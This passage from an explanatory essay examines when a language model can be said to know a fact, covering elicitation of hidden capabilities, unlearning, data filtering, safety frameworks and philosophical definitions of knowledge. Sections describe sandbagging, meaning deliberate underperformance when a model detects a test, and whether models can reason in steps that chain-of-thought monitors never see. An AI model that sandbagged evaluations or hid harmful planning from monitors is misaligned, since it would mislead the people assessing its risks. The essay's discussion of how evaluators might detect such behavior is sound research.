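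A password is an artificial way to hide a capability, and the researchers had trained the models to perform well when they received it. Capabilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a small-scale test, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later.

Conclusions about elicitation methods can also be premature. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on models with hidden capabilities. Activation steering, which edits a model's internal states as it runs, failed, and the paper recommended fine-tuning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) then found a form of steering that worked as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models, but the steering did not transfer between models that hid their capabilities in different ways.

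### Facts that survive unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning. If the model then fails questions on the subject, it may have lost the facts or only the ability to recall them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would happen if the fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning really removes this fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those of a model that had originally learned 1949. In mathematical terms,

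I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn sets of 785 facts that reveal little about each other, such as the years of different historical events. They then retrained the model on 628 facts from each set and tested it on the other 157. Learning when one event happened doesn't tell a model when another did, so if accuracy on the 157 also recovers, the model must have kept those facts.

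For all three unlearning methods tested, retraining brought accuracy on facts learned in pretraining back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Lucky guesses contribute to this figure but don't explain it. If the original model scored 75% on four-option questions, a model that had lost every fact would still score 25% by guessing, or a third of that. Corrected for guessing, an 88% recovery would then be about 82%. Unlearning therefore left these facts stored in the model.

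The result was different for invented birthdays that the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods left less than 35% of the original accuracy, which is not far above guessing if the original model was almost always right. A method that seems to erase invented facts may therefore leave facts from pretraining in place. Results from other experiments that teach models invented facts by fine-tuning, including many on reversal and two-hop questions, may also not hold for facts from pretraining.

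The test can't prove that a fact is gone, because if a model hid each fact separately, retraining on some would not bring back the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by making a model hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

Later work has found similar weaknesses. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back unlearned content. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining restored 27 to 30 percentage points of accuracy in models unlearned with two versions of a leading method. Some other models recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A low score after retraining is weak evidence of removal unless the model still works normally. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*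 (2026) reports a method that leaves less for Deeb and Roger's test to recover, even compared with models that scored equally low before retraining.

### Leaving dangerous facts out of pretraining

Developers can try to keep a model from storing dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents containing terms related to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models trained on the filtered data did no better than chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options, and their general abilities did not suffer.

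The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the knowledge either, though it quickly undid one of the safeguards added after pretraining. One would expect these results if the filtered models had to learn the facts and the others only had to recover them.

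Slow relearning does not directly measure what a model has stored. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way to rescale some of the weights of a model trained on unfiltered data without changing its outputs. Afterwards, this model relearned more slowly than the filtered one, although it had lost no information. The paper also notes that even perfect filtering removes only what the excluded documents contributed. A model may still learn or work out related facts from the harmless documents that remain.

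Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, since unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarizes the results, which cover models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in the larger models. Frontier models are far larger still, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues.

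A model without dangerous facts in its weights can still use them when they are in its context. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore still help someone who has a search engine. The researchers add that such a person could search without the model, so the extra help may be small.

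### What developers and governments expect

Developers now generally acknowledge in their safety frameworks that tests can miss capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI aims to measure the full extent of a model's capabilities before release. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. It did not need to prove that Astra had those capabilities before making the announcement. "Critical" is the framework's highest level and calls for safeguards even during development.

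Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case for risk. Outside reviewers of its risk reports should know how evaluations can mislead. This approach can adapt as elicitation methods improve, but it leaves more to the company's judgment than a fixed list of tests would.

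*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their elicitation matches what attackers could manage. It gave one framework 75% for including fine-tuning, tools and teams of models, and for tying the effort to attackers' likely resources. A higher score would have required details such as how much computing power the company would use for fine-tuning.

The AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, has a checklist for its researchers. They should set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and record which methods worked and which made no difference. They also consider what different attackers could do, since few criminals have the skill or computing power to build a team of models.

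### Failed recall or deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. Failed recall and sandbagging both lower *r*, so evaluators can't distinguish them by score alone, but they should produce different patterns of errors. Failed recall depends on features of the fact and the question, such as how rare the fact is and whether the question reverses it, so it should be about as common in ordinary conversations as in evaluations. Sandbagging should depend on whether the model has signs that someone is testing it, or on whether a good score would have consequences.

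An evaluator could therefore ask the same questions with and without signs of a test, and compare dangerous facts with harmless ones that are about equally rare. A difference in performance would not prove that the model was underperforming on purpose. Safety training can make a model refuse questions on a dangerous subject in any setting, and models can also respond to context for reasons unrelated to tests. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite models that gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated.

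Training may help to distinguish the two causes. A few examples restored most of a password-locked model's coding ability, whereas reinforcement learning recovered only about 10% of the facts that Qwen3-8B had failed to recall. The tasks are too different to compare closely, and MMLU, which is the closest of Greenblatt's tasks to factual recall, needed hundreds of examples. Still, if a handful of examples suddenly improved a model's performance across many subjects, that would suggest a general cause rather than many separate failures of recall.

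Under OpenAI's framework, the response to sandbagging is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it. If that fails, the company would assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities, based on results without sandbagging. This is sensible, but it requires some way to identify which results are free of sandbagging.

### Does hard reasoning have to be written out?

Some researchers hoped that models' trouble with two-hop questions would be good news for safety. The argument runs roughly as follows:

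1. A plan to cause serious harm takes many steps of reasoning.
2. Models often can't combine even two facts without writing the steps down.
3. A model planning serious harm would therefore have to write out its reasoning.
4. People, or other models, could read that reasoning and intervene.

Balesni and colleagues examined the second step because it is important. Their models failed with two invented facts but sometimes succeeded when one fact was real, so they warned that artificial experiments can produce failures that do not carry over to frontier models.

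Results from late 2025 and 2026 models have weakened the second step further. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of one set of two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning, and an informal test put GPT-6 Astra at four or five hops. The second step mistakenly treated a lower bound on capability as an upper bound. Older models' failures showed only what those models did with particular facts and prompts, not what a language model could learn to do, or even everything the tested models could do. For example, adding filler tokens raised Gemini's score without any change to its weights.

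A weaker version of the argument may still hold. Planning a cyberattack takes much more than looking up five facts in a row, since it involves weighing options and reacting to surprises, and models still do far better on hard problems when they reason before answering. But nobody knows how many hops would be enough for a harmful plan, or whether hops are the right measure. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing the fourth step directly, by giving a model realistic tasks while another model monitors its reasoning and tries to catch misbehavior.

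Another approach looks at a model's design instead of its answers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures the depth of the computation a model can do without passing information through human-readable text. This depth limits how many consecutive steps the model can take unseen, whatever the prompt. Looped layers would raise the limit, but a model may use much less depth than its design allows.

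The paper also discusses measuring what models can do without written reasoning, which is closer to what matters for safety. The main obstacle is again elicitation, for which no standard method exists. Extensive fine-tuning might teach the model something new, while too little might miss a capability the model is hiding. Developers also can't use such tests to predict, before training, which capabilities a model will have.

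### The case for testing ordinary use

Many evaluations should measure how a model performs in ordinary use rather than the most it can do. A hospital choosing a model to answer staff questions needs to know how it scores on typical questions with the settings staff will use, including errors caused by failed recall. The hospital gains nothing from a fact that the model produces only after someone supplies the first letter, so heavy elicitation would make the model look more reliable than it is.

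A similar argument applies to some safety evaluations. Several of the best tests of whether a fact is stored give help that an attacker wouldn't have. A first-letter hint requires knowing the answer, and WikiProfile's passage tasks supply the text leading up to the answer. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to get, which is a weaker standard than complete removal. By the weaker standard, a stored fact that no realistic user could extract may do no harm.

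Realistic use of a model can include more than ordinary questions. Any user can let the model think, try several times or improve the prompt, all without knowing the answer. If the weights are public, users can also fine-tune the model. People keep finding new methods, and a developer can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. The right amount of elicitation therefore depends on who will have access to the model, what they can do with it and for how long. An evaluation of a customer-service system can reasonably stop at ordinary questions, but one used to support releasing a powerful model's weights should also test these other methods.

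### What a report of a negative result should state

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting the results. Registration is especially useful for negative results because evaluators must decide beforehand how much elicitation is enough. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop as soon as the model has failed convincingly.

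The number of questions also limits what a negative result can show. If a model fails all *n* questions in a test, and they are independent samples of the subject, its true success rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in a row, the estimated upper limit on the model's success rate is about 1%. This limit applies only to the same kind of question in the same setup, so the model could succeed more often with a better prompt.

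A report that a model lacks a capability should therefore state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards and tools, and whether it could think first
- whom the result is meant to cover, and whether those people could only send prompts or could also fine-tune the model
- every elicitation method tried, including those that made no difference, with the number of attempts and the number and quality of any training examples
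- the format of the questions, the score that guessing alone would give, and how many questions the model refused
- how well the same methods brought out comparable facts or skills that the evaluators knew the model had
- what the evaluators did to detect sandbagging, and whether any unlearning or filtering had taken place
- the highest success rate that the results leave open
- what would call for a new test, such as a better elicitation method or a decision to release the weights

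The fifth item would probably help readers most. If the methods recover only 60% of the stored harmless facts that are about as rare as the dangerous ones, a score of 30% on the dangerous facts suggests that the model has stored about half of them.

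## When it is right to say that a model knows a fact

When a model has stored a fact but rarely recalls it, an evaluator must decide whether to report that the model knows it. Researchers use at least five standards for this, and a model can meet some but not others. The table applies each standard to Gemma 2 9B and the Volvo B58, the bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, using results from Gekhman and colleagues.

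| Standard | Does Gemma know that Volvo makes the B58? |
|---|---|
| It answers correctly on demand | No. It gives "BMW" a probability of 76%. |
| It answers correctly under every fair wording and in both directions | No. It fails on one ordinary wording, which is enough. |
| It answers correctly under some prompt | Unclear. "Volvo" has a probability of 1.2%, so it comes up about once in 80 attempts, and the researchers used only one wording. |
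| Its outputs rank the right answers first | No. "BMW" is the most probable answer, and "BMW Group" ties with "Volvo Buses" when the model judges each answer. |
| Its internal states hold information that a probe can read | Yes. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. |

Gemma's weights are the same in every row, so the verdicts differ only because the standards do.

### Where each standard goes wrong

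Much early research counted a model as knowing the capital of Germany if it completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". But Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining Knowledge* that a model may do that and still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A single correct answer can also be a lucky guess.

Requiring the right answer under every wording and in both directions deals with these problems, but it rules out much of what people ordinarily claim to know. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a man called Jack who rarely sees his neighbor, Beatrice Ogden. Jack can't come up with her name when asked who lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. By the strict standard, Jack doesn't know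 where Beatrice lives, although he could address a letter to her.

It is too generous to say that a model knows a fact if any prompt can get the right answer from it. Elga and Rayo mention reverse phone books, which listed the same numbers as an ordinary phone book but sorted them by number. Anyone with an ordinary phone book could also find out who had a given number, by reading through hundreds of pages. If knowing a fact only requires that some procedure can extract it, the ordinary phone book would count as knowing who had each number. Ranking has a similar weakness, because someone has to supply the right answer before the model can rank it.

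A probe's success may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model knows. Suppose a researcher trained a powerful classifier on scanned encyclopedia pages until it could pick out the true statements about each topic. The pages would contain the information, but the classifier would find and interpret it. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by testing a simple probe on facts that were absent from the probe's training data. This kind of test still doesn't show that the model itself uses what the probe finds.

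### What philosophers require

Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models and asked 105 people how much they agreed with each. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. Nearly all the definitions require the statement to be true, so the table lists only their other requirements.

| Definition | What the model must do | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
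|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent true belief | Believe the statement and everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Believe it for a reason that someone can at least partly trace | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | Have it in a store of knowledge, with no further conditions | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
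| Intellectual virtue | Believe it as a result of aiming at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Predictive success | Believe it and, as a result, make mostly correct and relevant predictions | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so each answer moves their percentages by nearly three points. It also left out the requirement about what follows from a belief, so some of the support for coherent true belief may be support for any true belief.

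The researchers then asked Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and that platypuses have fur and lay eggs. But it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers. By the coherent-belief definition, it therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know by the justification definition, because when asked to explain, it listed the features of mammals and noted that platypuses are an exception to some of them. It also knew by the predictive definition, since "mammals do not lay eggs" leads to correct predictions about nearly all mammals.

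The failure reflects a problem with the definition more than with Llama. Many people who know that platypuses lay eggs would also agree that mammals don't, meaning it as a generalization. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If they did, a mathematician who accepted a set of axioms would already believe every theorem that follows from them. Applied strictly, the definition would also count every reversal failure as complete ignorance. A model that can name Bob as Alice's husband but can't name Alice as Bob's wife would know neither fact, because each follows from the other.

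The virtue definition was the most popular with the philosophers but is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues suggest looking inside the model to distinguish recall from guessing. That would exclude a model that only guesses Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name, but it would not show that a model that recalls the birthplace was aiming at the truth.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

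All but one of these definitions require belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a model's internal representation should meet, each to a greater or lesser degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled questions that the model should have learned.
- **Coherence:** it stays the same when the wording changes, and it fits with negations and combinations of the same statements.
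- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in choosing what to output.

Accuracy alone is too weak a test of whether a model knows a fact. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that had labeled common facts with more than 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could be coherent without tracking the truth. Researchers can test whether the model uses a representation by altering it and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

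The probe in the B58 example does well on accuracy. But Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and four kinds of relation, so their results give little evidence about coherence or uniformity. Use is the hardest condition for hidden knowledge to meet. If the information the probe found had strongly guided Gemma's output, the model would have answered "Volvo" far more often than once in 80 attempts. A model may use such information weakly, or only in other tasks, but the ranking doesn't show that it does.

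### Knowledge relative to a task

Elga and Rayo argue that a description of what someone knows has to include the conditions under which each piece of information is available, so they would not settle Jack's case with a yes or no. Their best example is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt".

The answer is "dreamt". Most readers could already spell it, and if someone had told them it ends in "mt", they might have thought they already knew that. The puzzle is still hard because information that is available for spelling a word isn't automatically available for finding a word from its ending. In Elga and Rayo's view, a person who solves the puzzle gains no new information, only access to old information for a new purpose.

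They record this in an access table, which lists conditions and the information available in each. An access table can also be made for a language model. This one describes Qwen2.5-72B and the word "unilateralism", using results from Xia and colleagues.

| Condition | Can the model use the link between the definition and the word? |
|---|---|
| It sees the definition and must name the word | No, in 21 attempts |
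| It sees the definition and four options | Yes, in all four orderings |
| It sees the definition and the letter *u* | Yes, in 20 of 20 attempts |

Elga and Rayo suggest attributing a belief to a person when the person's table predicts enough of the behavior that people normally expect from someone who has it. They reject the rule that a person believes whatever is available to them under at least one condition. Jack's table predicts some of the expected behavior, so his is a borderline case.

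Someone still has to decide how finely to divide the conditions. A table with a separate row for every possible prompt would list everything the model outputs without explaining any of it. Elga and Rayo want the rows to be fine enough to capture the subject's behavior but coarse enough to reveal a pattern. For example, "asked in reverse" is a useful row, but splitting it by day of the week would be useful only if models' performance varied by day.

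### How well this fits the four gaps

An access table fits reversal very well, since Jack has the same problem that GPT-4 has with Tom Cruise's mother. Elga and Rayo deliberately leave the underlying mechanism open, so the table can also describe reversal without settling whether the weights contain one fact or two, though this is a limitation for anyone who wants to fix the problem.

The table can represent knowledge of rare facts if its entries are probabilities, which Elga and Rayo prefer to all-or-nothing entries. In the invented scores for Cecco Angiolieri's birthplace, Siena had a probability of 27% when the question gave only his name and 73% when it came with a passage about his life. A table can show both figures, whereas saying that the model knows or doesn't know the fact requires choosing an arbitrary cutoff and one of the two conditions.

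Whether a model knows a fact in a long context is hardly a yes-or-no question. The model is like a person with an unread contract on the desk, who doesn't yet know the notice period but can find it. It makes more sense to measure how reliably the model finds a fact at a given context length, with a given number of near matches. For a 2023 model, the results might also need to be reported separately for facts at the beginning, middle and end of the context.

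Two-hop questions are the hardest to fit. In Elga and Rayo's preferred version, the probabilities in each row must be consistent, so if two facts each have a probability of 99% in the same row, anything that follows from them together must have at least 98%. A model that has both facts available at once should therefore be able to combine them. But in Allen-Zhu's tests, most models did little better than guessing even with both facts in the prompt.

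*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* raises the same problem for people. Someone may see at once that A implies B and that B implies C, yet miss that A implies C. The paper attributes this to thinkers' limited capacity to process what they have. It describes a machine that applies rules to a formula for a fixed time. The machine can get from A to B, or from B to C, but runs out of time before it gets from A to C.

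This better describes a model that has to answer in one pass through its layers. It also fits the finding that thinking helps, since thinking gives the model more passes. Access tables can still describe some two-hop failures over stored facts, where the second fact is available when the question names its subject but not when the question only describes that subject. So the tables improve on a yes-or-no verdict for all four gaps, but two-hop questions also require an account of how much processing the model can do.

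### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists separate knowledge from behavior in a more general way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to show it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they do expect objects to fall and drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

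*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. It uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a failed test always means a missing ability. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still show the tested ability in the probabilities it gives to different answers. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of reading human abilities into a model's output too easily.

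The obvious objection to this distinction is that it can excuse any failure. Whenever a model gets a fact wrong, its defenders can say that it knows the fact but that something prevented the model from using it.

Firestone's example of a chimpanzee called Nim shows how to answer this. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that obstacle by raising Nim among people and teaching him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a language than their failure to speak.

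Anyone who claims that a model has hidden competence should likewise name the obstacle and predict what the model will do once it is removed. Xia and colleagues' first-letter test comes close to meeting this standard, because the cue helped far more than fresh attempts did. GPT-3's failure to name the invented celebrities from their descriptions is more like Nim's. GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, even on a test that didn't require it to produce the name.

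People also excuse failures to recall a fact more readily in themselves than in machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. Researchers who treat a person's failure to recall a name as a slip need a reason to treat the same failure in a model as ignorance.

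### How far the comparison with human memory goes

A person with a word on the tip of the tongue can't say it, but can reject wrong suggestions and often guess its first letter and rough length. Calderon and colleagues compare this to a model recalling a fact only after thinking, since in both cases extra effort brings out something that was already there.

But Xia and colleagues do not claim that models have tip-of-the-tongue states. People in that state usually realize that they would recognize the word, whereas models tend to give a wrong answer fluently and confidently. When the researchers let 14 models report such a state on the same English definitions, Gemma 3 27B did so 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. The number of words that a model failed to name but could recognize varied only about fourfold across models, so the reports seem to depend more on the model's family than on its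 memory.

People and models also differ in how often they recognize an answer they failed to recall. In an earlier study that Xia and colleagues cite, people picked the right answer from four options for 33.7% of the general-knowledge questions they had failed to answer from memory, when chance would give 25%. The models recognized nearly nine in ten of the English words they had missed. However, the two tests used different material, and nobody has tested people on the definitions given to the models.

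The biggest difference between people and language models may be in how well they recall facts in reverse. People who memorize pairs of unrelated words in a laboratory can generally recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. Models fine-tuned on facts in one order usually score near zero when tested in the other order.

Human memory looks more like a model's when it involves a fixed sequence. Elga and Rayo ask readers whether they usually loop the lace around their right thumb when tying a shoe. Some people can't answer until they tie a shoe or imagine tying one. Similarly, some of Allen-Zhu and Li's small models could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone.

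### Whether to avoid the word

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution favored human ancestors who left descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it may not.

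A more practical reason to avoid the word "know" is that it misleads readers. Someone who hears that a friend knows where Oasis played their first gig will expect the friend to recognize the answer, answer a reworded question, and probably name the band when given the club. A model may do only some of these things. "GPT-4 named Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" gives readers more accurate expectations than either "GPT-4 knew" or "GPT-4 didn't know".

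Banning the word "know" would go too far. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, only 7% of the computer scientists and 22% of the philosophers denied that something non-human could know things. The respondents were more doubtful about language models. 34% of the computer scientists and 11% of the philosophers thought that models know things now, while 55% and 24% thought that they could in principle. When a model reliably gives the right answer across the wordings and directions that its users are likely to need, people who are told that it knows the fact will mostly expect the right things of it.

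In other cases, it is better to name the condition, as in "recalls it when asked directly" or "recognizes it among four options". Saying that a model does not know a fact requires more care, because a model can fail a single question about a fact it has stored. The claim is much better supported if the model still fails after an evaluator has tried several fair wordings, let it think before answering, and given it a suitable cue.
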